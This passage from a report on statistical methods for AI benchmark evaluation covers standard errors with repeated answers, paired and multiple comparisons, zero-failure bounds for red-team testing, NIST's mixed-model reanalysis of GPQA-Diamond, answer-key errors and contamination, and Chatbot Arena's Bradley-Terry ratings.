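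Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions, Var(x), is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question, E[σᵢ²], is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions takes as many answers as asking each question twice but halves the variance, so adding questions is better if writing them costs nothing. Answers to the same question also form a group, so five answers to each of 100 questions are not 500 independent results. The evaluator should average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error.

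On a multiple-choice test where the model answers immediately, the evaluator can remove the luck completely. If the correct answer is B and the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.7, the score for that question is 0.7. This doesn't work when a model reasons in writing first, because the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance. On a true/false test, a model's probability of answering correctly might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likelier answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance of these probabilities, Var(x), rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer was already 1/4 (1/12 between questions plus 1/6 from randomness in the answers), so it doesn't fall, and averaging repeated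 answers can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, although the model itself is unchanged.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

A benchmark score is mostly useful for comparison with another model's. If the models answered different questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If they answered the same questions, an evaluator can subtract B's score from A's on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. This is a paired comparison, and its standard error is

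SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two models' question scores. The last term removes variation that the models share because some questions are hard for both.

Here is an invented example. Two models answer the same 500 questions. Model A scores 84% and model B scores 81%.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 55 |

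The standard errors are 1.64 points for A and 1.75 for B. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is √(1.64² + 1.75²), or 2.40 points. The difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.7 to +7.7.

The paired interval uses the difference between the models' scores on each question. The models disagree on 65 questions, with a difference of +1 on 40 and −1 on 25, and the difference is 0 on the other 435. The variance of these differences is 65/500 − 0.03², or 0.129, so the standard error is √(0.129/500), about 1.6 points. The interval now runs from about −0.2 to +6.2. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,100 questions for each model to be this precise.

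The paired interval still includes zero, so these results don't rule out that the models are equally good. But if A had correctly answered one of the 55 questions that both models got wrong, the lower end would have been just above zero. One question shouldn't change the conclusion from "no difference" to "A is better", so it makes more sense to report the whole interval than only whether it includes zero.

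The correlation in this example is 0.55, within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic reports between leading models on popular benchmarks, so the gain from pairing is realistic. Pairing only requires keeping the score for every question. Outsiders cannot do the calculation when companies publish only averages.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing and repeated answers reduce noise. In most paired comparisons, random variation in a model's answers to the same question contributed more noise than the choice of questions. For example, when two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points before the 95% interval excludes zero. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per question lowers it to 2 to 4. Miller had recommended repeated answers without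 measuring their effect on real benchmarks, and Wang's results suggest that they matter at least as much as pairing.

Miller's paper also includes a formula for the number of questions an evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size.

### The objection for small test sets

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. The factor 1.96 comes from that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that it understates uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred.

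They also argue that small benchmarks are increasingly common because good questions are expensive. CUAD, a test of reading contracts, has 510 documents and cost an estimated $2 million. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems. Even a large benchmark becomes small when an evaluator reports a separate score for each topic.

For their main simulation, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 tests in all. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Besides the normal approximation, they tried the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores and measures how much the average varies. On small tests, both methods' intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they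 were meant to. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to their targets at every size.

The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After S correct answers out of N, the probability distribution for the true accuracy is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from about 84% to 99.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Given the starting assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this interval, an interpretation that is not valid for an ordinary confidence interval.

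Bowyer and colleagues found larger problems in more complicated cases. On small tests with grouped questions, the ordinary formula and Miller's clustered one both missed their target, and only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups reached it. For paired comparisons on small tests, every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of the target.

However, the main simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees that the interval reaches its target coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also ran a fairer test by repeating the simulations with other distributions. The result was weaker, but the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal approximation and often did better.

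Later simulations support the warning about small tests but not every recommendation. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods on tests of fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score and advises strongly against the bootstrap. But for paired comparisons, Arawjo found that a simple formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method and was much faster. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that the Wilson interval's coverage fell to 89% in an extreme case, with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%.

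The Bonett–Price method adds 1 to each of the two counts of disagreements and 2 to the number of questions, then applies the ordinary paired formula. In the invented example with 500 questions, the counts become 41 and 26 out of 502, and the interval is still about −0.2 to +6.2. With only 20 questions, if A alone is right on four and B alone on none, the ordinary paired interval runs from about +2 to +38 points, which suggests that A is better. The Bonett–Price interval runs from about −2 to +39. The Bonett–Price interval is more sensible, because four disagreements that all favour A are no stronger evidence than four heads in a row from a coin.

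### Zero failures

The normal approximation is least accurate when there are no failures. If a model produces no harmful outputs in n trials, the standard error is zero, as it was for 20 correct answers out of 20, so the interval has zero width whether n is 5 or 5,000.

A better bound comes from asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

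p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials the upper bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. After 300 clean trials, the two-sided Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper end of 1.3%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the argument to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about 0.6%, or one failure in 170 prompts.

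A test of 300 conversations may be good enough for a common, minor fault, but not for a rare and serious one. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 conversations. The test would miss this 99.7% of the time, but a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 such outputs daily. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

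Kaur also examines how well a clean result distinguishes two possible failure rates. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts, and one that fails once in 2,000 has a 77% chance, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the safer model. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model, so the same test is informative about common failures.

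Testers can learn more from each trial by making the model more likely to fail. In Kaur's example, a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from an ordinary benchmark for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But if the attack also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would provide no evidence, so a high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test.

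*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful outputs more often, to estimate how often the original would produce them. It finds that many harmful outputs that are rare in a "safe" model would still occur at the scale of real use. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outside testers often can't use it. It also relies on a model judge to recognise harm, so harm that the judge misses isn't counted.

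The 3/n rule also requires independent trials that resemble actual use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are a single group of related questions, and a model that refuses all of them may still comply with a different request.

### Comparing many models

A leaderboard compares many models at once, which increases the risk of finding a difference that isn't there. The p-value is the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call the gap statistically significant if this probability is below 5%. Comparing every pair of four models takes six tests. If the tests were independent and the models equally good, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

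The tests aren't independent, because each model appears in three of the pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and got at least one false finding 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowered the rate to 4%.

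Holm's correction gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 36 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. Once a p-value is too large, that comparison and all the remaining ones count as not significant.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction to a table from the Llama 3 report. The table lists nine models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, of which eight are neighbours in the ranking. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction:

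| Higher-ranked model | Next model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |

All three gaps would have passed an unpaired test at the 5% level without Holm's correction, so the result depends on correcting for all 36 comparisons. It also depends on using unpaired tests, which Chandrahas had to do because the report doesn't include the models' answers to individual questions. He therefore describes three as an upper bound on the number of gaps that fail. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, in the middle of Anthropic's range, pairing would reduce the standard errors by about 30%, and all three gaps would survive the correction. The reanalysis shows only that the published averages were not enough to rank these models, not that the models were equally good.

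Pairing doesn't always make the differences between ranked models statistically significant. Mandujano Reyes analysed six small models' answers to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Before correction for multiple comparisons, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly, with or without pairing. After correction, only three did, and one of those narrowly missed significance under another reasonable method.

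Large gaps can remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, even on a small test. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine recent models in pairs on about 160 tasks, and 34 of the 36 differences remained significant. The correction was more lenient than Holm's because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false finding. Even with this correction, two differences between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including a gap of 1.2 points between Muse-Spark-1.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

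The model at the top of a leaderboard is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 entries shared first place with 79.2%, they estimated that luck had added about 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. They also found a leading group of 13 entries that could not be put in order using the benchmark's 500 tasks. To check their method, they ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, their correction for luck reduced the average error in the top score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

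## NIST's reanalysis of GPQA-Diamond: what a score is a measurement of

Miller's standard errors treat the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population. Someone who only wants to know how well a model does on the published questions needs a different, usually much narrower, interval. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a report that separates these two cases, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested 22 language models on three popular benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests general knowledge in many languages.

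### Who decided the right answers

GPQA-Diamond is a reference dataset of 198 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing gives about 25%. It comes from a larger set, GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), by David Rein and colleagues. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the full set of 448 questions. Other specialists, who had or were studying for PhDs in the relevant field, answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes on average.

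Diamond contains only the questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most non-specialists answered incorrectly. The test oracle is therefore the question writer's answer, backed by two people who reached it independently. Specialists scored 65% on the full set, though leaderboards such as Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* list this as their score on Diamond. They must have scored higher on Diamond, because it includes only questions that specialists answered correctly.

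### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller and colleagues define benchmark accuracy as performance on exactly the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as expected performance on the wider population of similar questions that could have been in it. The estimates are often the same number. If a model averages 84% on GPQA-Diamond, 84% is a reasonable estimate of both, but the uncertainty is different.

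In Miller's formula, the variance of a score has one part from differences between questions and another from luck in the answers. For generalized accuracy both count, because another test would have different questions. For benchmark accuracy only luck counts, because a repeat of the test would use the same questions. With n questions and K answers to each, the two variances are

generalized: (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K) / n

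benchmark: E[σᵢ²] / (nK).

Asking each question more times can therefore make the benchmark variance as small as the evaluator likes, but not the generalized variance.

This is why two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose two models answer the 198 questions many times, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. Model A gets 170 right and model B gets 165. Both are right on 155 questions, only A is right on 15, and only B is right on 10. A is certainly better on this benchmark, by 2.5 percentage points, because repeating the test would give the same result. But this is weak evidence that A would do better on new questions. The paired 95% interval for the difference in generalized accuracy runs from about −2.4 to +7.5 points, which includes zero.

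Real models are not this consistent, but the same thing happens with them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary for general readers, says that some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. It also compares the widths of the intervals that three methods produce:

| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard error of the question scores | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
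| Formulas that use repeated answers | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

Evaluators often treat repeated runs of the same problem as separate problems, which gives the wrong interval for both purposes. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each, and submitted the programs to the official judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site. If an evaluator pooled each model's 495 results and used an interval for a simple proportion, the typical model's interval would be about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for these 99. With correct paired intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

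The right choice depends on the claim. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) recommends the fixed-benchmark view for reporting performance on a published test or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider view when the problems stand in for a population of tasks. Most leaderboard readers presumably want the wider view, because they want to know how a model would perform beyond those 198 questions. A developer checking whether an update changed a model's answers to a fixed set of questions needs only the fixed-benchmark view.

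### How the mixed model works

Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which predicts each mark from the language model that answered and the question it answered. The simplest version for right-or-wrong answers has four parts.

1. Each language model j has an ability aⱼ, and each question i has a difficulty dᵢ, on the same scale.
2. The probability p that the language model answers correctly depends on the gap between them: log(p/(1 − p)) = aⱼ − dᵢ. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. It can take any value, while p always stays between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%.
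3. The difficulties come from a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
4. Each repeated trial is an independent draw, with probability p of a right answer.

Software finds the abilities and the σ that best fit the trials of all the language models together. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. The abilities are fixed effects because the evaluator wants to know about these particular language models, and the difficulties are random effects because the questions represent a larger population.

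To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages p over the whole distribution of difficulties, including difficulties that no question in the test has. Suppose a language model has an ability of 1.5 and σ is 2. Its probability of a right answer is 82% on a question of average difficulty, 38% on one a standard deviation harder, and 97% on one a standard deviation easier. The probability falls by 44 points on the harder question but rises by only 15 on the easier one, so the average over all difficulties is about 71.5%. Converting an ability score to an accuracy therefore requires knowing how much the questions vary in difficulty.

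Keller and colleagues found that the GLMM gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as a plain average, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from the GLMM's assumptions. The simple version above assumes that one curve describes the difficulties for all 22 language models, so each language model's results help to estimate the spread for the others. A plain average estimates the spread separately for each language model.

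The gain can be large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a similar model to compare the criticisms that people and AI systems made of scientific papers. When the researchers compared the average results for each paper, the difference in correctness between the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2 was barely significant (p = 0.046). The mixed model, which used every individual criticism, gave a p-value below 0.001. Both analyses used the same data, so a reader who doubts the mixed model's assumptions should also doubt the lower p-value.

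Some of these assumptions are doubtful for benchmarks. Question difficulties may not follow a normal distribution, especially if a test combines very different subjects. Related questions aren't independent. The simple version also assumes that a question is equally difficult for every language model, but chemistry questions may be easier for a model trained heavily on chemistry. Evaluators can add terms for subjects or groups of questions, and NIST points out that a GLMM provides some ways to check its assumptions. A plain average requires fewer assumptions, but the questions must still be a fair sample for it to estimate generalized accuracy.

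The statistical model also estimates the difficulty of every question. For the 22 language models, the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder than those in physics and biology. The question writers had labelled each question as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level, but the typical difficulty for language models was almost the same at all three levels. People and language models may find different things difficult, or the labels may be wrong even for people. The results don't show which explanation is correct, but in either case a score on the "expert" questions shouldn't be read as a sign of expert ability.

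### Two ways to score 83%

An average also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions every time. In BIG-Bench Hard, the language models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which contains word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the fallacies, the penguin questions produced results that differed more from one question to another but were more consistent when a model answered the same question again.

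When answers are marked right or wrong, the variance between questions and the average variance within them add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's average score. For an average of 83%, the total is 0.14. Two tasks with the same average have the same total, so the one with more variance between questions has less within them, which is why one kind of variation was higher where the other was lower.

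The division matters to anyone using the model, as two invented extremes show. One model always answers the same 83 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 17 wrong. Another has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly. If a user asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the first model still scores 83%, while the second scores about 96% on questions with two options if its attempts are independent. But the first model's failures are predictable, so its developer can identify the 17 questions and work on them, or users can avoid them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents and recommends reporting how much the results on each task vary between runs, along with the average.

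Programming and maths results are often close to the first extreme. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so repetition could remove little random variation. Even with unlimited runs, the typical model's interval for new problems would have been only 14% narrower than with one run, compared with 42% in Miller's worked case, where the probabilities are evenly spread. Wang's larger gains from repetition came in paired comparisons, which had already removed much of the variation between questions. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3, and models would probably have been less consistent at higher settings.

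Ye studied this pattern in a collection with 10,000 stored answers to each maths problem, from eight combinations of older models and tests. The best-fitting curve for the success probabilities was U-shaped, with most problems close to 0 or 1. In the extreme case, where a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, it scores 50% on every run and its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty. With 198 questions, an interval designed for new problems would still be about 14 points wide. Ye developed intervals that account for this pattern and apply to any summary of the distribution, such as the share of problems that a model solves at least half the time.

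Ye used them to compare a small maths model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with a version that other developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. Each model had answered each of 1,060 problems 128 times. The original solved between 57% and 65% of the problems at least half the time, and the further-trained version solved between 67% and 72%. But the original solved 89.1% of the problems at least once, and the further-trained version 87.1%. The extra training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and there is no sign that it enabled the model to solve more problems. An average would combine these two results. The evidence for the improvement is not overwhelming, because Ye's interval for the difference only just excludes zero (1.5 to 15.6 points) and the intervals from three other methods include zero.

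No number of failed runs can show that a model will never solve a problem. If a model fails a problem in all 128 runs, its true success rate on that problem could still be as high as 2.3%, by the same calculation as for zero harmful outputs. Ye therefore gives only a lower limit for the share of problems that a model can ever solve.

Few evaluators can run each question 128 times. With five runs, the success rate on a question can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so a chart of the raw rates shows the underlying distribution poorly. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of smooth curves to such results. With five runs per task, its estimates stayed close to a reference based on 80 runs. The method can also estimate how much rewording a prompt changes the score, by treating each wording as an item. Rewording is part of the variation that, as Messing complained, standard intervals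 leave out.

### Wrong reference answers

All of these calculations assume that the marks are right, so a confidence interval does not widen to account for invalid questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies three ways a question can be invalid. Its wording may allow several answers when the key accepts only one, the key may be wrong, or the grading software may reject a correct answer because of its format.

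Grading faults can substantially change a model's score. *The Metanym Game* (2026) scored twelve models on GPQA-Diamond, then scored the same responses again, giving credit only to those that explicitly stated a final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 80.8% to 77.3%, a loss of seven questions.

A recent audit found errors in many of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems that experts wrote and reviewed. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, had earlier asked second reviewers to check a random sample and estimated that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The earlier estimate,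 made by the usual method of expert review, was too low by a factor of about eight. If the second reviewers missed the same errors as the first, a larger sample would have made the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

High error rates also occur outside difficult maths. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn English questions into database queries. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 of its 1,534 development tasks and found errors in 68, or 34%. The 95% Wilson interval for the error rate across the whole development set is about 28% to 41%. BIRD's team had updated the benchmark in November 2025 but had left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

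Estimating an error rate like this requires a random sample. Auditors often save time by checking only the questions on which models disagree with the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found a wrong key in 23.8% of about 1,000 such questions. It warns that this is the success rate of the search, not the error rate of the benchmarks. The method also misses any question where the models give the same wrong answer as the key.

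Errors in an answer key often change models' scores more than their ranking. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 questions from a medical benchmark, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published answers, still rejected the answers to 125. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and left their order unchanged, except that two models were no longer tied. Part of the rise comes from how the questions were chosen, because most of those audited were ones that the leading models disagreed about or that every model had missed. Clinicians still need to check the rejected answers, since AI models made the judgements.

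The ranking is less reliable when the best models score close to 100%. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3% on GPQA-Diamond, or about seven wrong answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%, about two more. Vals AI reports in *GPQA Diamond* that it has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are saturated, meaning too close to the top to separate models. If just seven of the 198 answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 96%, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the errors.

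Nobody can tell from the scores whether this is the case. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for wrong answer keys using a model closely related to the mixed model, and flagged six of 165 GPQA-Diamond questions. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on an option that the key marks as wrong. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would a correctly keyed question with a tempting wrong option, and GPQA's wrong options were designed to be plausible. The paper treated all six keys as correct because only specialists could judge them.

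### Questions that don't represent the task

Generalized accuracy refers to the same kind of hypothetical population as Miller's standard errors. For GPQA-Diamond, that population would have to be the science questions that specialists might have written and that would have passed the same filter. The filter removed questions that most non-specialists could answer and questions that specialists disagreed about. Working chemists face many questions of both kinds, so we would learn little about how useful a model is in a laboratory from even a perfect interval for generalized accuracy.

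The score also depends on the mixture of subjects. A model that answers 95% of physics questions and 80% of chemistry questions correctly scores 87.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 83% if four-fifths of the questions are about chemistry. Neither score is wrong, and adding more questions in the same proportions would not bring them closer together. An evaluator can correct for this by weighting each subject, but first has to decide what mixture the intended users will ask about.

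Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They took the most recent free problems on LeetCode, and call the assumption that these are a random draw from a larger population "an idealisation". They therefore also report intervals for the fixed set of 99 problems.

### Questions seen in training

GPQA's questions are public, so a model's training data may also include them and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorised an answer gets the same mark as one that works it out. In a statistical mixed model, memorisation can therefore lower the estimated difficulty of the questions or raise the estimated ability of the AI model.

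*The Metanym Game* tested the same twelve models on newly generated word puzzles, and their scores had a 0.98 correlation with their GPQA-Diamond scores. This suggests that the models' ranking on GPQA-Diamond does not just reflect memorisation, but it does not show that the scores themselves are right. *The Metanym Game* notes that the correlation would survive if training had raised every model's GPQA score equally. If newer and larger models had seen more of the questions, contamination would also have exaggerated the gaps between strong and weak models.

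Keeping the questions secret is a more direct solution. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on sequestered data, which their developers can't see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can supply a dataset and a task for NIST to test leading models on, and developers can submit a model to learn how it compares with others on the same data.

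AITE begins with models that interpret images and video in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet replace a test like GPQA-Diamond. It is due to grow in four phases, and the first accepts only a limited number of outside models and tasks. NIST warns that results on so few datasets should not be taken to predict performance in all real uses, so the programme addresses contamination before representativeness.

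Secrecy also makes wrong reference answers harder to find, because outsiders can't check the questions. *SALUS* could audit BIRD because BIRD's tasks were public. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, so only Epoch AI and people it had given access to could find most of the 42% with errors. A sequestered test therefore needs its own audits, preferably by specialists who did not write the questions.

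## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by users' votes

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by users' votes rather than against an answer key. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became the best-known public ranking of language models. Its operators renamed it LMArena and later Arena, and it is now a company.

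### One vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a vote works. Suppose the tenant with the landlord's letter pastes it into the site and asks for a summary. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The tenant can vote for either answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until one model seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it doesn't count votes from people who have already seen them. The operators also filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker, because these could reveal which model wrote an answer.

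Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they could not expect thousands of strangers to apply the same scale. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes depended on a single exchange. By June 2026 the site had collected 82 million votes, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

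### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would be unfair because models face different opponents. A model that wins 60% of its votes against the strongest competitors may be better than one that wins 80% against weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, avoids this by giving each competitor one strength score. The probability of a win depends only on the difference between two scores. On Arena's scale, which comes from the Elo ratings of chess players, the formula is

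P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

| A's lead in points | A's expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

These win rates count a tie as half a win for each model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that the site records every win or loss twice and every tie as one win and one loss. If A leads B by 100 points, for example, A might win 49% of the votes and B 21%, with 30% ties.

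The formula also predicts results between models that have rarely met, because odds multiply along a chain of opponents. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 in 68% of their meetings, which is odds of about 2.1 to 1. The older GPT-4 beat Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in 70% of theirs, or 2.3 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives about 5 to 1, so GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Llama 2 7B about 83% of the time. In their 106 direct meetings it won 86%. (The two rates for each pair add up to 100%, so they either leave out ties or split them.)

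Software fits the scores by finding the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. In the basic version, these scores make each model's predicted number of wins, given the opponents it met, equal its actual number. The site originally used the chess method, which adjusts both players' scores after every game, so its results depend on the order of the games. Fitting all the votes together gives the same scores whatever the order.

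Adding 500 points to every score would not change any prediction, so the scale has no natural zero. The operators anchored the scale by setting one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. A score of 1,400 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. If every model's answers became worse by the same amount, the scores would stay the same.

### Intervals and sampling

For the confidence intervals, Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap, which resamples the votes, with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is not exactly right. They chose the sandwich method because its intervals were narrower in large samples.

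Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, approximate the standard error of a model's rating as 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes it has received against opponents of equal strength. The standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. At 3,000 votes, the 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the rating. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 18,500 votes.

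The approximation treats votes as independent, but users can vote as often as they like, so the resulting interval is probably somewhat too narrow, as with Miller's grouped questions.

Since November 2025, Arena has given each model a unique rank by score and shown this uncertainty as a "rank spread", which runs from the best to the worst position that the models' intervals allow. A model in third place with a spread of 1 to 8 hasn't been shown to be better than the one in sixth.

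The site shows some pairs of models more often than others. In the early data, GPT-4 Turbo was paired with Claude 2.1 3,053 times and with Llama 2 7B 106 times, because the operators concentrated votes on pairs that were harder to separate. To compensate, Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair. If the probabilities were proportional to those counts, a vote on the Llama pair would count about 29 times as much as a vote on the Claude pair.

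Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the reweighting and describes the scores as unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are. Reweighting does correct for how pairs of models are chosen, at least on average over many votes. But it cannot correct for a change in the prompts after a model has left the site, or for a company's choice of which of its models to publish.

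### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer a long answer with headings and bullet points simply because it looks thorough. In August 2024 the operators introduced an adjustment for this, which they call style control, and in 2025 they made it the default. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases:

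log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in headings) + …

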